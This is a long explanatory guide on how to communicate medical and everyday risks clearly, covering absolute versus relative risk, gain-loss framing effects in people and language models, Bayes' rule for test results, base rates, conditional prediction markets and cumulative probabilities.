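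A very small risk has to be written either with a large denominator, as in "1 in 10,000", or with decimals, as in "0.01%". One experiment in the review found that people remembered whole percentages best and did worse with each extra digit after the decimal point. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, people read about a risk and then reported it as a percentage. The odds of a correct answer were about three times as high for a risk of 2% as for one of 0.01%. It isn't clear whether small percentages are hard to understand or just hard to convert, but "1 in 10,000" avoids the decimals.

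No format is ideal for a list of side effects with risks of 3% and 0.04%. Writing them as 300 in 10,000 and 4 in 10,000 makes them easy to compare, but 300 in 10,000 is less familiar than 3%. If the user is mainly asking about the 3% risk, the assistant could leave it as a percentage and add that the other side effect is much less common, at 4 in 10,000. If the user wants to compare the two, a shared denominator is better.

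### When a risk changes

Suppose large trials show that the heart drug lowers the chance of a fatal heart attack within a year from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. If p₀ is the risk without the drug and p₁ the risk with it, there are three common ways to express the change:

absolute reduction = p₀ − p₁ = 0.002 − 0.001 = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points

relative reduction = (p₀ − p₁) / p₀ = 0.001 / 0.002 = 50%

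number needed to treat = 1 / (p₀ − p₁) = 1 / 0.001 = 1,000

The number needed to treat is how many people must take the drug, on average, for one to benefit. If 1,000 people take the drug for a year, one avoids a fatal heart attack, one has a fatal heart attack anyway, and the other 998 would not have had one with or without the drug.

The relative reduction can stay the same while the benefit changes enormously:

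| Risk without the drug | Risk with the drug | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction | Number needed to treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 0.1 points | 1,000 |
| 20 in 1,000 | 10 in 1,000 | 50% | 1 point | 100 |
| 200 in 1,000 | 100 in 1,000 | 50% | 10 points | 10 |

A drug that "halves the risk" could belong in any of these rows. The percentage also depends on the direction of the change. A fall from 2 to 1 in 1,000 is a 50% decrease, but a rise from 1 to 2 in 1,000 is a 100% increase, because relative change is measured against the starting risk.

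Doctors respond very differently to the same benefit depending on how it is described. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well*, general practitioners imagined being a 55-year-old woman who could take a drug for ten years. Of those told that the drug would cut the risk of cardiovascular death by 50%, 68% said they would take it. Another group was told that it would raise the chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, which is the same fall in risk (from 2% to 1%), and only 18% of them said they would take it.

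However, the two descriptions in this experiment differed in more than the measure they used. The second was about avoiding death and gave both the starting and final chances, which the first left out. A doctor who read only "50%" could reasonably have imagined a much larger benefit. The experiment therefore shows how persuasive an incomplete description can be, but not how much of the gap comes from using relative figures.

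The measure used to describe a treatment's benefit also affects whether patients accept it. *What do we know about communicating risk?* (Moore, Derry and colleagues, 2008) describes a study of people with high blood pressure. Few refused treatment when they saw its benefit as a relative risk reduction, but 23% refused when they saw the absolute reduction, 32% when they saw the number needed to treat, and 56% when they saw their own probability of benefiting.

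Trevena and colleagues warn that the number needed to treat may increase the perceived effect of a treatment, and that patients often understand it poorly. If the number is 1,000, some patients may be discouraged that 999 people take the drug for nothing, while others may notice only the one person it saves. This makes it a poor choice when the assistant doesn't know how the reader will take it.

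The share of patients who refuse a treatment doesn't show how well it was explained, because patients can sensibly disagree about whether a cheap, safe pill is worth taking for a benefit of 0.1 percentage points.

The safest approach is to give both risks: "About 2 in 1,000 people like you have a fatal heart attack within a year without the drug, and about 1 in 1,000 with it." Readers can calculate all three measures from this sentence, but they can't calculate either risk from any one of the measures. For example, an absolute reduction of 0.1 percentage points could be a fall from 0.2% to 0.1% or from 50% to 49.9%.

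An assistant can then add the difference between the two risks, such as "one fewer person in every 1,000". Trevena and colleagues recommend giving the difference alongside both risks where possible. They report that people in one study perceived the risk as lower when shown a starting risk and then the increase, and that this approach seems to work best with a picture. Ancker and colleagues consider the evidence for that effect weak.

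Relative figures are still useful for adapting a result to a particular person. If a drug halves the risk for everyone, someone whose starting risk is 20 in 1,000 can expect it to fall to 10 in 1,000, even if the average trial participant had a starting risk of 2 in 1,000. This works only if the relative effect is similar across groups, so the assistant should state that assumption.

Using different measures for benefits and harms is especially misleading. The heart drug also raises the risk of a serious bleed within a year from 2% to 3%. An assistant could truthfully write that the drug "halves the risk of a fatal heart attack and raises the risk of serious bleeding by only one percentage point". But among 1,000 people, that means one fewer fatal heart attack and ten more serious bleeds. The drug might still be worth taking, since a bleed is usually less bad than death, but the user can't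 judge that without comparable numbers.

Researchers have not established how often assistants give a relative risk without the absolute one. Assistants could easily do so when summarising a press release or abstract that contains only the relative figure. If a user pastes in a headline saying that a drug "halves the risk", the assistant should look for the starting risk in the original study. If it can't find it, it should explain that the benefit could be large or tiny.

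### Gains and losses

An assistant can describe the risk of a serious bleed by giving the number of people who have one (3 in 100, loss wording) or the number who don't (97 in 100, gain wording). A framing effect occurs when the choice of wording changes what people think or decide.

In the best-known example of how wording affects choices, from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 600 people are at risk from a disease. One programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. Most people prefer the first. But when the first programme is described as one in which 400 people will die, people tend to prefer the gamble, although the outcomes are the same.

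Trevena and colleagues note that framing effects vary across clinical situations, so an assistant can't predict how a particular patient will respond. There is some evidence that loss wording makes side effects seem more likely. *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* reports this for three of its four cases. Participants also put their own risk well above the figure they had just read. However, some of the risks were 0.1% or 0.01%, and participants could answer only in whole percentages, so they couldn't have entered those figures exactly.

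Language models show framing effects too. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 240 scenarios about health, money, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. In each, a person considers an action, such as a treatment or an investment, with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of success. The researchers worded each chance neutrally, as a gain and as a loss, which made 2,880 prompts. For example, one prompt might give an "80% chance of success" and another a "20% chance of not succeeding". The models had to say whether the person should go ahead by answering "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

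The advice differed between gain and loss wording in 32.4% of cases, but it reversed between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. Most changes were smaller steps towards caution with loss wording. Of the 2,153 changes, 1,301 went from "uncertain" with gain wording to "no" with loss wording, and another 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". A test that counted only complete reversals would have missed nearly all of these changes.

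The 32.4% is an average over very different models. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, changed its advice in 63% of cases, and the other six did so in 22% to 33%. Wording also mattered more when success was less likely. The models rated each action's risk from 1 to 5, and loss wording raised the rating by an average of 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20% and 0.11 points when it was 80%.

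Models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt, so the researchers checked how much of the change was random. They gave three of the models more conversational versions of 32 scenarios and repeated each prompt three times. Answers to the same prompt differed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for prompts with opposite wording, so most of the difference came from the wording.

As a simple remedy, Zhang and colleagues then restated the probability in a standard form that includes both sides, such as a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure. In the same 32 scenarios, the share of cases in which the advice changed fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level of random variation. Telling the models to work out both probabilities themselves and base their advice on them was less effective, and the advice still changed in 22.8% of cases.

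The standard form makes a model consistent, which isn't surprising because it removes most of the difference between the two prompts. But a model can still be consistently wrong, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the advice improved because most of the scenarios have no correct answer. Even so, the remedy takes only one extra sentence from an assistant, and it prevents a user's choice of words from accidentally affecting the advice.

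A user's wording can sometimes justify different advice. Someone who writes "there's a 40% chance this fails" may be more worried about failure than someone who writes "there's a 60% chance this works". But the assistant can't tell whether the wording reflects a preference or was copied from a leaflet, so it would do better to ask how bad failure would be.

Models seem less sensitive to wording when they are given medical evidence and asked what it shows. In *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026), Yun, Kapoor and colleagues gave eight models summaries of clinical trials along with questions such as "Does X work for Y?" or "Does X not work for Y?" Another model judged whether each pair of answers agreed about what the trials found.

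A model's answers agreed 76.2% of the time when it answered the same positively worded question twice, and 72.0% of the time when one question was worded positively and the other negatively. The change in wording therefore accounts for only about four percentage points of disagreement, and far more of the disagreement had other causes. Using plain language instead of technical terms made no significant difference.

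The effect was larger in longer conversations. Over four turns, the simulated patient mentioned a friend's experience and online testimonials, then asked for confirmation that the treatment was safe (or dangerous). Agreement was 78.4% when both conversations were positive and 70.7% when one was positive and the other negative. This gap is not due to wording alone, because the patient was also putting pressure on the model by that point. It suggests that an assistant should return to the trial's figures as a conversation goes on, because its earlier answers may have drifted towards what the user expects.

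But more information doesn't always help. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), Chandramouli and Gernand gave models choices like Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. The models could first read up to four of seven cards on topics such as the options' cost, reliability and worst case. Without any cards, all six models chose the safe option less often when the options were worded as losses than as gains, by 27 to 79 percentage points.

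Reading cards shrank the gap for most models. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points with no cards to 4 with four cards. But GPT-4o-mini's fell from 60 points to 36 with two cards, then rose to 66 with four. Qwen3 235B's fell from 69 points to 2, then rose to 10.

Even the improvements are hard to interpret, because most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble and so gave a model new reasons to choose the safe option, whether or not it had become less sensitive to wording. Without cards, small rewordings also shifted one model's gap by as much as 50 points. A developer who tests only one version of a question could easily conclude that a model has a severe framing problem or almost none.

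Chandramouli and Gernand turned off or avoided step-by-step reasoning in the models they tested. They cite a 2026 comparison of 20 models by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, in which wording a choice in terms of gains or losses affected conversational models but not reasoning models. This finding seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' results, in which two reasoning models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each changed their advice in about a third of cases.

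The tasks may explain the difference. When the choice is between a sure outcome and a gamble, a model that reasons can calculate that both wordings describe the same outcomes, and so give the same answer to each. No such calculation can settle whether to accept a treatment with a 40% chance of success, so the wording can influence the answer more. Patients' questions are usually more like the treatment question.

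These experiments tested how wording affects a model, so they don't show how a model's wording affects readers. An assistant could give consistent advice and still alarm one user with "3 in 100 have a serious bleed" and reassure another with "97 in 100 don't". Giving both numbers is a reasonable precaution here too: "Of 100 people like those in the trial who take the drug for a year, about 3 have a serious bleed and 97 don't. Without the drug, about 2 have one and 98 don't."

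## Conditional probabilities and test results

The 3% risk of bleeding describes one group, the people who take the drug. A medical test involves two groups, the people who have the disease and the people who test positive, and they are easy to confuse. Even if 80% of women with breast cancer test positive, the share of women with positive tests who have breast cancer can be below 10%.

Both figures are conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of one thing given that another is true. Statisticians write the chance of A given B as P(A | B), and swapping A and B can change the answer greatly. Everyone who wins a lottery has a ticket, so P(ticket | win) is 100%, but P(win | ticket) is tiny.

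A user who types "my mammogram was positive and the test is 80% accurate" wants to know the probability of cancer given a positive result, but has probably quoted the probability of a positive result given cancer. An assistant also needs the probability of cancer before the test and the test's false positive rate to calculate what the user wants to know.

### From the test to the patient

Suppose 1% of the women who attend routine screening have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer (its sensitivity) and for 10% of women without it (its false positive rate). Bayes' rule combines the three numbers:

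P(cancer | positive) = P(cancer) × P(positive | cancer) / [P(cancer) × P(positive | cancer) + P(no cancer) × P(positive | no cancer)]

= (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.008 / 0.107 ≈ 7.5%

The top of the fraction is the share of all women who have cancer and test positive, and the bottom is the share of all women who test positive, whether or not they have cancer.

The same case is easier to follow in counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 99 also test positive. In total, 107 women test positive, and 8 of them, about 7.5%, have cancer. Most positives are false because so few women have the disease.

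A positive result still matters, because it raises the chance of cancer from 1% to 7.5%. Among the 893 women who test negative, 2 have cancer, or about 0.2%. Telling a worried user to ignore a positive result would be a worse mistake than letting them overestimate their chance of cancer.

Bayes' rule is simplest when written in odds. Before the test, the odds of cancer are 1 to 99. A positive result is eight times as common in women with cancer as in women without it (80% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds by eight. The odds become 8 to 99, which is a probability of 8 in 107.

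### What counts do for readers

Doctors get this wrong too. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, describe a study from 1982 in which 95 out of 100 physicians put the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram at between 70% and 80%. The correct answer was 7.8%. (That version of the problem has a slightly lower false positive rate, which gives 8 women in 103.)

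Gigerenzer and Hoffrage suspected that percentages made problems of this kind harder. They gave 60 students in Salzburg 15 such problems, some stated in percentages and some in natural frequencies, which are counts from one imagined group. An answer counted as correct only if both the number and the student's working were right. The students solved 16% of the problems stated in percentages and 46% of those stated in natural frequencies.

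With percentages, 23% of the answers repeated the sensitivity (80% in the screening example) or adjusted it slightly, so this mistake was more common than the correct answer. With counts, the share fell to 12%. Other students only multiplied the base rate by the sensitivity. In the screening example, that gives 0.8%, the share of all women who have cancer and test positive.

Counts help because they already contain the base rate. Someone who reads "8 of the 10" and "99 of the 990" only has to add 8 and 99, then divide 8 by the total. Counts lose this advantage if each group starts from its own round number. For example, an assistant might write that 800 in 1,000 women with cancer test positive, and 100 in 1,000 women without it. Both statements are true, but a reader who adds them up gets 800 out of 900, or 89%. Percentages that describe groups of women instead of one woman don't help either.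 In a second experiment by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, with 15 students, the two kinds of percentage produced about the same number of correct answers.

A 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs pooled 35 papers on the question. They estimated that in a typical experiment, 4% of people solve the problem with conditional percentages and 24% with natural frequencies. The odds of a correct answer are about seven times as high with natural frequencies (95% confidence interval 4 to 12). That is a large effect for a change of wording, but about three-quarters of people still fail with natural frequencies. The share who succeed with them ranges from 2% to 90%, depending on the problem and the people.

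Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) found in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* that many participants who were given counts converted them back into percentages before calculating, which made an easy problem hard again.

Pictures help with both probabilities and natural frequencies. McDowell and Jacobs estimated that adding a picture raises the share of correct answers by 22 or 23 percentage points. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, a tree diagram that splits the 1,000 women into branches raised the share of correct answers from 6% to 22% with probabilities and from 42% to 60% with natural frequencies.

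People with medical training also benefit from counts. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students answered correctly 7% of the time with probabilities and 45% with natural frequencies. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) reported that physicians using frequencies answered correctly 46% of the time.

Here too, readers may not notice that they have misunderstood. *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests* found that almost nobody could interpret prenatal test results given as percentages, while almost 30% could when the results were given as natural frequencies. Yet people rated the information about equally useful in both formats.

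All these experiments asked people to calculate the probability themselves. An assistant can do the calculation, so the reader only has to understand the result, which is easier. Probably more than 24% of people would therefore understand "of 107 women who test positive, about 8 have cancer". But the experiments still give a reason to show the counts. A reader who expects 80% and sees only "7.5%" may think the assistant has made a mistake, and showing the 99 false positives explains why the figure is so low.

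### Getting the calculation wrong

The most obvious mistake an assistant could make is to calculate the wrong number. In *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Li and Rui (2024) tested 15 models on problems that supplied every figure Bayes' rule needs. The best models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did well and outperformed people, while weaker models made arithmetic errors or misread the question. Newer models are much better at mathematics, so a current assistant is unlikely to get a textbook problem wrong.

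The same models did badly when the problem looked less like a textbook exercise. Li and Rui described a sample of 100 computer science and humanities professors and asked for the probability that one of them, Jason, was a computer scientist. In one version 75 were computer scientists, and in the other 25 were. The odds should be nine times as high in the first version, whatever the description of Jason, because the starting odds are 3 to 1 instead of 1 to 3.

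When the description was neutral, four of the six models gave this ratio or something very close to it. But when Jason sounded like a typical computer scientist, GPT-4o put the probability at 78% in the first version and 74% in the second. If the first answer was right, the second should have been about 28%. All six models largely ignored the base rate in this way, as people had in earlier studies. This error is called base-rate neglect. A doctor makes it by diagnosing a rare disease because the symptoms match it well, without considering how rare it is.

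A small change to the prompt could fix the problem. When Li and Rui asked the models to "compute" the probability rather than "indicate" it, the models could switch to applying Bayes' rule step by step. A patient who asks "Do I have cancer?" uses neither word, so an assistant can't rely on the question to prompt the calculation.

These results are now old, and more recent tests examine different tasks. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), models judged whether evidence supported scientific claims. Leading models were underconfident. Telling them the 50% base rate helped only somewhat, and further training on scores that reward accurate probabilities helped much more. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) uses a puzzle about a man and a woman, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimate who is the doctor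 before and after learning that one of them has performed surgery, and separately estimate how many doctors and nurses perform surgery. A researcher can then check whether a model's final answer follows from its own assumptions.

Both studies test the probability a model arrives at, but not whether a patient would understand its explanation of a screening result.

*Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases* (Araya, 2025) examines how reasoning models present their reasoning on a children's puzzle. A card is hidden in one of three books, one of which is beside a cat. The card is beside the cat 90% of the time, and in 20% of those cases the cat denies it. When the card is elsewhere, the cat truthfully says so 90% of the time. In 100 rounds, the cat says "it is not next to me" 27 times, and the card is next to it in 18 of those, so a cat that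 says this is probably lying.

The models explained the puzzle in counts only when Araya told them to, and even then inconsistently. Araya used only one puzzle and models from early 2025. Still, the result suggests that an assistant may solve a problem correctly and then explain it in the format readers find hardest.

### Swapping the condition in the sentence

An assistant can also calculate 7.5% correctly and attach it to the wrong group. These sentences all describe the same 1,000 women:

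| Statement | Count | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer who test positive | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Women who test positive and have cancer, as a share of all positives | 8 of 107 | 7.5% |
| Women without cancer who test positive | 99 of 990 | 10% |
| Women who test positive and don't have cancer, as a share of all positives | 99 of 107 | 92.5% |
| Women who get a correct result, positive or negative | 899 of 1,000 | 89.9% |

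An assistant might correctly calculate that 92.5% of positive results are false, but then write that the test "has a false positive rate of 92.5%", when that rate is 10%. Or it might write that the test "is wrong 92.5% of the time", when the test is right for about 90% of women. A user who believes either statement might stop going for screening.

Ordinary language makes the swap hard to spot. "A false positive is unlikely" could mean that few healthy women test positive, which is true here, or that few positive results are false, which is not.

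Lawyers call the same mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) discusses a case in which the evidence included matching zipper pull tabs, and the prosecutor argued that a match "just by chance" was very unlikely. This argument could mean that an innocent person's zipper would rarely match, or that a person whose zipper matches is rarely innocent. The paper adds that putting the formulas for these two probabilities into words doesn't help much, because the two statements sound equivalent.

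The mistake is widespread among the public, journalists, lawyers and judges, according to *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022), which is about investigations of suspected misconduct by medical staff. Suppose only 1 in 1,000 innocent nurses would, by chance, be on duty for as many deaths as a particular nurse was. Among 10,000 innocent nurses, about 10 would have a record like that. If one more nurse was harming patients and had the same record, each of the 11 would have about a 9% chance of being guilty. Someone making the mistake would instead conclude that the nurse had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being innocent.

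Patients also reverse conditional probabilities when they interpret test results. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which patients mistook a test's sensitivity for the chance of having the disease, even with familiar conditions such as strep throat and heart attacks. A user may therefore misread an assistant's correct statement about sensitivity in the same way.

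Nobody seems to know how often assistants swap the condition themselves. Tests of models usually grade only the final number, so a model that answers "7.5%" gets full marks however it would have explained that number to a user. The best protection is probably to begin with the group that the user belongs to. "Of 107 women who test positive, about 8 have cancer" is hard to misread as the share of women with cancer who test positive. An assistant should also avoid calling a test "80% accurate", because a reader can't tell which row of the table that refers to.

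### Using a base rate that doesn't fit the user

The 7.5% applies to women who had a routine screening test. Suppose the user had a mammogram because she found a lump, and 10% of women with a lump like hers have cancer. Of 1,000 such women, 100 have cancer and 80 of them test positive, while 90 of the other 900 also test positive. Her chance of cancer after a positive result is 80 in 170, or 47%.

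An assistant that recites the famous screening example to her would get the arithmetic and the direction of the conditional probability right, but would still understate her risk by a factor of six. It would probably also sound especially trustworthy because it would be correcting a well-known error. This makes the mistake more dangerous, since false reassurance could lead her to delay a biopsy.

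With the same test, the answer depends heavily on the starting point:

| Chance of cancer before the test | Chance after a positive result |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 30% | 77% |

The table assumes that the test works equally well in every group, which may not be true. For example, tumours large enough to feel may be easier to detect.

Doctors call the starting point the pre-test probability, and they often estimate it badly. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) notes that practitioners often do poorly both at combining given statistics and at assessing realistic patients. An assistant can't get the figure from its own next-word probabilities either. The probability a language model assigns to a word isn't the share of similar patients who have a disease, as the subtitle of *Uncertainty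 estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* states.

Models also can't always recall a suitable base rate. In another of Li and Rui's experiments, models had to supply every figure themselves when judging which subject a graduate student was studying. When asked directly, GPT-4o estimated that 2% to 4% of graduate students were in agricultural and veterinary science. But when it applied Bayes' rule to a student who sounded suited to that field, it used base rates of 10% to 30%.

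An AI system can also learn the wrong base rate from its training data. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to decide whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, before and after advice from an AI screening tool. One version of the tool had learned from balanced data and the other from data with too many dengue cases, as might happen if developers collected it during an outbreak. The skewed version made it harder for people to judge when to rely on the tool, and its errors and people's neglect of base rates reinforced each other. The tool was a simple classifier, but a conversational assistant that learned mostly from published case reports, which favour unusual diseases, could plausibly have a similar problem.

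Telling a model to begin with the general population only partly solves the problem. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) includes a prompt that does this for clinical questions and then tells the model to update on the evidence. That works if the model updates on both the lump and the mammogram. If it updates only on the mammogram, it gets the screening answer of 7.5%. It could also count the lump twice, by starting from a figure for women with lumps and then raising it because of the lump.

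None of these studies tests whether an assistant asks the user why she had the test. That question takes one line, and the answer can change the estimate from 7.5% to 47%. If the assistant has no good figure for women with her symptoms, it should tell her that the screening figure doesn't apply and that her own chance is probably higher.

### When a market price comes with an "if"

Some prediction markets offer conditional contracts, such as "a recession next year if the central bank cuts interest rates". If the bank doesn't cut, the market cancels the trades and returns the money. The price therefore reflects traders' estimate of P(recession | cut). An assistant can sometimes work out the same figure from two ordinary contracts. If "a cut and a recession" trades at 23 cents and "a cut" at 50 cents, the conditional probability is 23/50, or 46%.

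Suppose market odds imply a 46% chance of a recession if the central bank cuts interest rates and a 24% chance if it doesn't. A user asks whether a cut would cause a recession. The probabilities are conditioned on the right event and may be accurate, but they don't show whether a cut would cause a recession, because central banks tend to cut rates when the economy is already in trouble.

Imagine 200 equally likely ways the coming months could go. The economy turns out weak in 100 of them and strong in the other 100, and the bank finds out which before it decides. Suppose also that a cut always lowers the chance of a recession by 10 percentage points, from 60% to 50% in a weak economy and from 20% to 10% in a strong one:

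| Economy | Recessions if the bank cuts | Recessions if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 45 of 90 | 6 of 10 |
| Strong | 1 of 10 | 18 of 90 |
| Both together | 46 of 100 | 24 of 100 |

A cut makes a recession less likely in both rows, yet overall, recessions are almost twice as common when the bank cuts. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If the bank cut in all 200 cases, there would be 60 recessions, or 30%. If it never cut, there would be 80, or 40%. Traders who understood this would still set the prices at 46 and 24 cents, because those are the correct conditional probabilities.

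Defenders of conditional markets accept the arithmetic but think the problem is manageable. The economist Robin Hanson, who has proposed using such markets to guide decisions, argues that the distortion comes from information that decision-makers have and traders lack. If traders also knew that the economy was weak, the prices would be 50 cents with a cut and 60 cents without one, which would correctly show that a cut was the better choice. Letting insiders trade and using the prices from just before the decision could reduce the distortion.

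That is a good answer for an organisation that can design its own market. It helps less with a price that a user sees months before a decision, when the information that will sway the bank may not exist yet. Late prices also have a weakness, because once a cut is almost certain, the bank would only hold back if something very surprising happened, and traders will factor whatever that might be into the price of the "no cut" contract.

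Another proposal is to make some decisions at random and cancel the trades on all the others. In the example, the prices would then be 30 and 40 cents, which show the true effect of a cut. A company could do this when choosing between two advertising campaigns, but a central bank is very unlikely to set interest rates at random. And if only one decision in a hundred is random, the market cancels 99% of the trades, which leaves traders little reason to do careful research.

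Defenders can also point out that many people want a forecast and don't care about the cause. A shop owner who will hear the bank's decision before ordering stock can use the 46% more or less as it stands. Someone who wants to know whether the bank should cut needs a different answer: "Traders think a recession is more likely if the bank cuts, but that may be because it cuts when the economy is weak. These prices don't show whether a cut would make a recession more or less likely."

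## Risks that add up over time and events that combine

The trial of the heart drug found a 3% risk of a serious bleed within a year, but many people take such drugs for ten years or more. To tell them their ten-year risk, an assistant needs a cumulative probability, the chance that something happens at least once over several exposures or a longer period. Multiplying 3% by ten gives 30%, which is too high, and the correct figure can't be calculated from the 3% alone.

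### At least once

The usual method is to work out the chance that the event never happens. If each exposure carries a risk p, the chance of escaping once is 1 − p. If the exposures are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances in the next, the chance of escaping n times in a row is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. Otherwise the event happens at least once:

P(at least once in n exposures) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

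For example, a "100-year flood" is a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any given year. The name suggests that a house that flooded last year is safe for a century, but its chance next year is still 1%. Over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of at least one flood is:

1 − 0.99^30 = 1 − 0.74 = 26%

A buyer who remembers only the 1% annual risk will badly underestimate the risk over 30 years, but adding up the years overstates it at 30%. Adding counts a house again each time it floods. Among 1,000 such houses on different rivers, about 300 floods would occur in 30 years, but only about 260 houses would flood, because some would flood more than once. The error is tiny when the total is small. Over three years, adding gives 3% and the formula gives 2.97%, but over a century, adding gives 100% and the formula gives 63%.

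The formula also works in reverse. If an event has a 20% chance of happening within a year and the monthly risk is constant, the chance of escaping each month is the twelfth root of 0.8:

monthly risk = 1 − 0.8^(1/12) = 1.8%

Dividing a 20% chance within a year by 12 gives a monthly risk of 1.7%, which is close enough for most purposes. But for a 90% chance within a year, dividing gives only 7.5%, while the correct monthly risk is 17.5%.

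### When the formula misleads

Suppose a tablet gives 2% of people a rash, and whether someone reacts depends entirely on their immune system. A user who is about to take 50 tablets asks for the total risk. The formula for independent risks gives 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%, but the true figure is 2%, because the same people react every time. An assistant that used the formula would overstate the risk by a factor of 32, even if its arithmetic were correct. Anyone who doesn't get a rash from the first tablet won't get one from the other 49.

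People's risks usually differ less starkly than that. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients on the heart drug have a 21% chance of a serious bleed each year, perhaps because they are old and have bled before, and the other 900 have a 1% chance. The average is 3%, as in the trial:

| Patients | At least one bleed in a year | At least one bleed in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at higher risk | 21% | 91% |
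| 900 at lower risk | 1% | 9.6% |
| All 1,000 | 3% | 18% |

Applying the formula to the average risk gives 26% over ten years, which is too high for the group as a whole and far off for every individual patient. High-risk patients account for most of the bleeds in the first year but add few new cases later, because by then most of them have already had one. A patient who has taken the drug for five years without a bleed is probably in the lower-risk group, so an assistant that knows this history should lower its estimate.

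Differences between people always make the group's total lower than the formula's answer, but a risk that grows over time can make it higher. A warmer climate could raise a yearly flood risk from 1% to 2%, and bleeding from a drug may become more likely with age. Other side effects mostly appear in the first few weeks and then become rare. A one-year trial can't show which pattern a drug follows.

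An assistant can still give a ten-year figure if it states the assumptions behind it: "If the risk stayed at 3% every year and was the same for everyone, about 26 in 100 people would have a serious bleed within ten years. The trial lasted only one year, so the real figure could be quite different."

### How people judge accumulating risks

Few American drivers wore seat belts in the late 1970s. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein suggested that drivers were thinking about one trip at a time. They estimated that 1 trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury, risks that are easy to dismiss. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chance of death rises to 1% and the chance of at least one disabling injury to 33%. They noted that this assumes accidents strike randomly and independently. A sober,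 careful driver's risk would be lower than average.

They then gave 79 people, mostly students, either the single-trip or the lifetime figures. Of those who saw the lifetime figures, 39% expected to wear seat belts more often, compared with about 10% of those who saw the single-trip figures. A law requiring seat belts or air bags had the support of 78% of the lifetime group and 54% of the single-trip group.

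The two groups also read different arguments. The single-trip group read that seat belts were "just not necessary", and the lifetime group read that they were "quite important", so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the numbers. The researchers didn't check whether anyone actually wore a seat belt.

Schwalm and Slovic (1982), in *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials*, turned the lifetime figure into television and radio messages and tested them on 285 people. Among those who received both kinds of message, 31% reported wearing seat belts more often afterwards, compared with 6% of people who received no message. But among those who received only the radio messages, the figure was 11% to 14%, no better than for a film about drunk driving that didn't mention seat belts (14%). Many of the measured attitudes did not differ significantly between groups.

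The wording of the messages was also more alarming than the source. The original one-in-three figure counted any injury that disabled someone beyond the day of the accident, which could include a sprained wrist, but the announcer told listeners that one in three of them would be "injured seriously".

More recent research suggests that people underestimate cumulative risks on average but that many overestimate them. *Communicating COVID-19 exposure risk with an interactive website counteracts risk misestimation* describes a quiz in which people guessed the chance that at least one person at an event had COVID-19. The average guess was only 2.5 percentage points too low, because large errors in both directions nearly cancelled out.

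Stating the total may not be enough to convince people. On the day before Thanksgiving 2020, Fansher, Walls and colleagues (2025, *Narrative visualizations*) showed Americans the chance that a dinner for ten would include someone with COVID-19. Among the 532 who planned to eat with people from outside their household, those who saw only a bar chart of the total became about 5 points less worried on a 100-point scale. Those who saw a series of pictures that built up the total step by step ended up about 5.5 points more worried than the bar chart group, although this difference narrowly missed the study's strict threshold for significance. The two groups remembered the risk about equally well, so the steps may have made the number more believable. Four weeks later, the groups did not differ significantly in their worries or plans.

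The materials in that experiment gave a 40% risk for ten guests when 4% of the community was infected, which is what adding ten risks of 4% would give. The formula gives 34%, and the true figure would probably be lower still, because guests from the same household tend to catch the virus together.

Even so, we can't expect most people to raise 0.96 to the tenth power in their heads. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, a study of decisions about hazardous weather in aviation, argues for showing decision-makers the cumulative risk directly. An assistant can do that and add one line explaining the calculation, such as "each year there is a 99% chance of no flood, and 30 years in a row without one happens about 74% of the time".

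### Several things happening together

Suppose a family can move house in August only if their buyer pays on time, the bank approves a mortgage and the builders finish the kitchen. Each has a 70% chance. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them happen is:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34%

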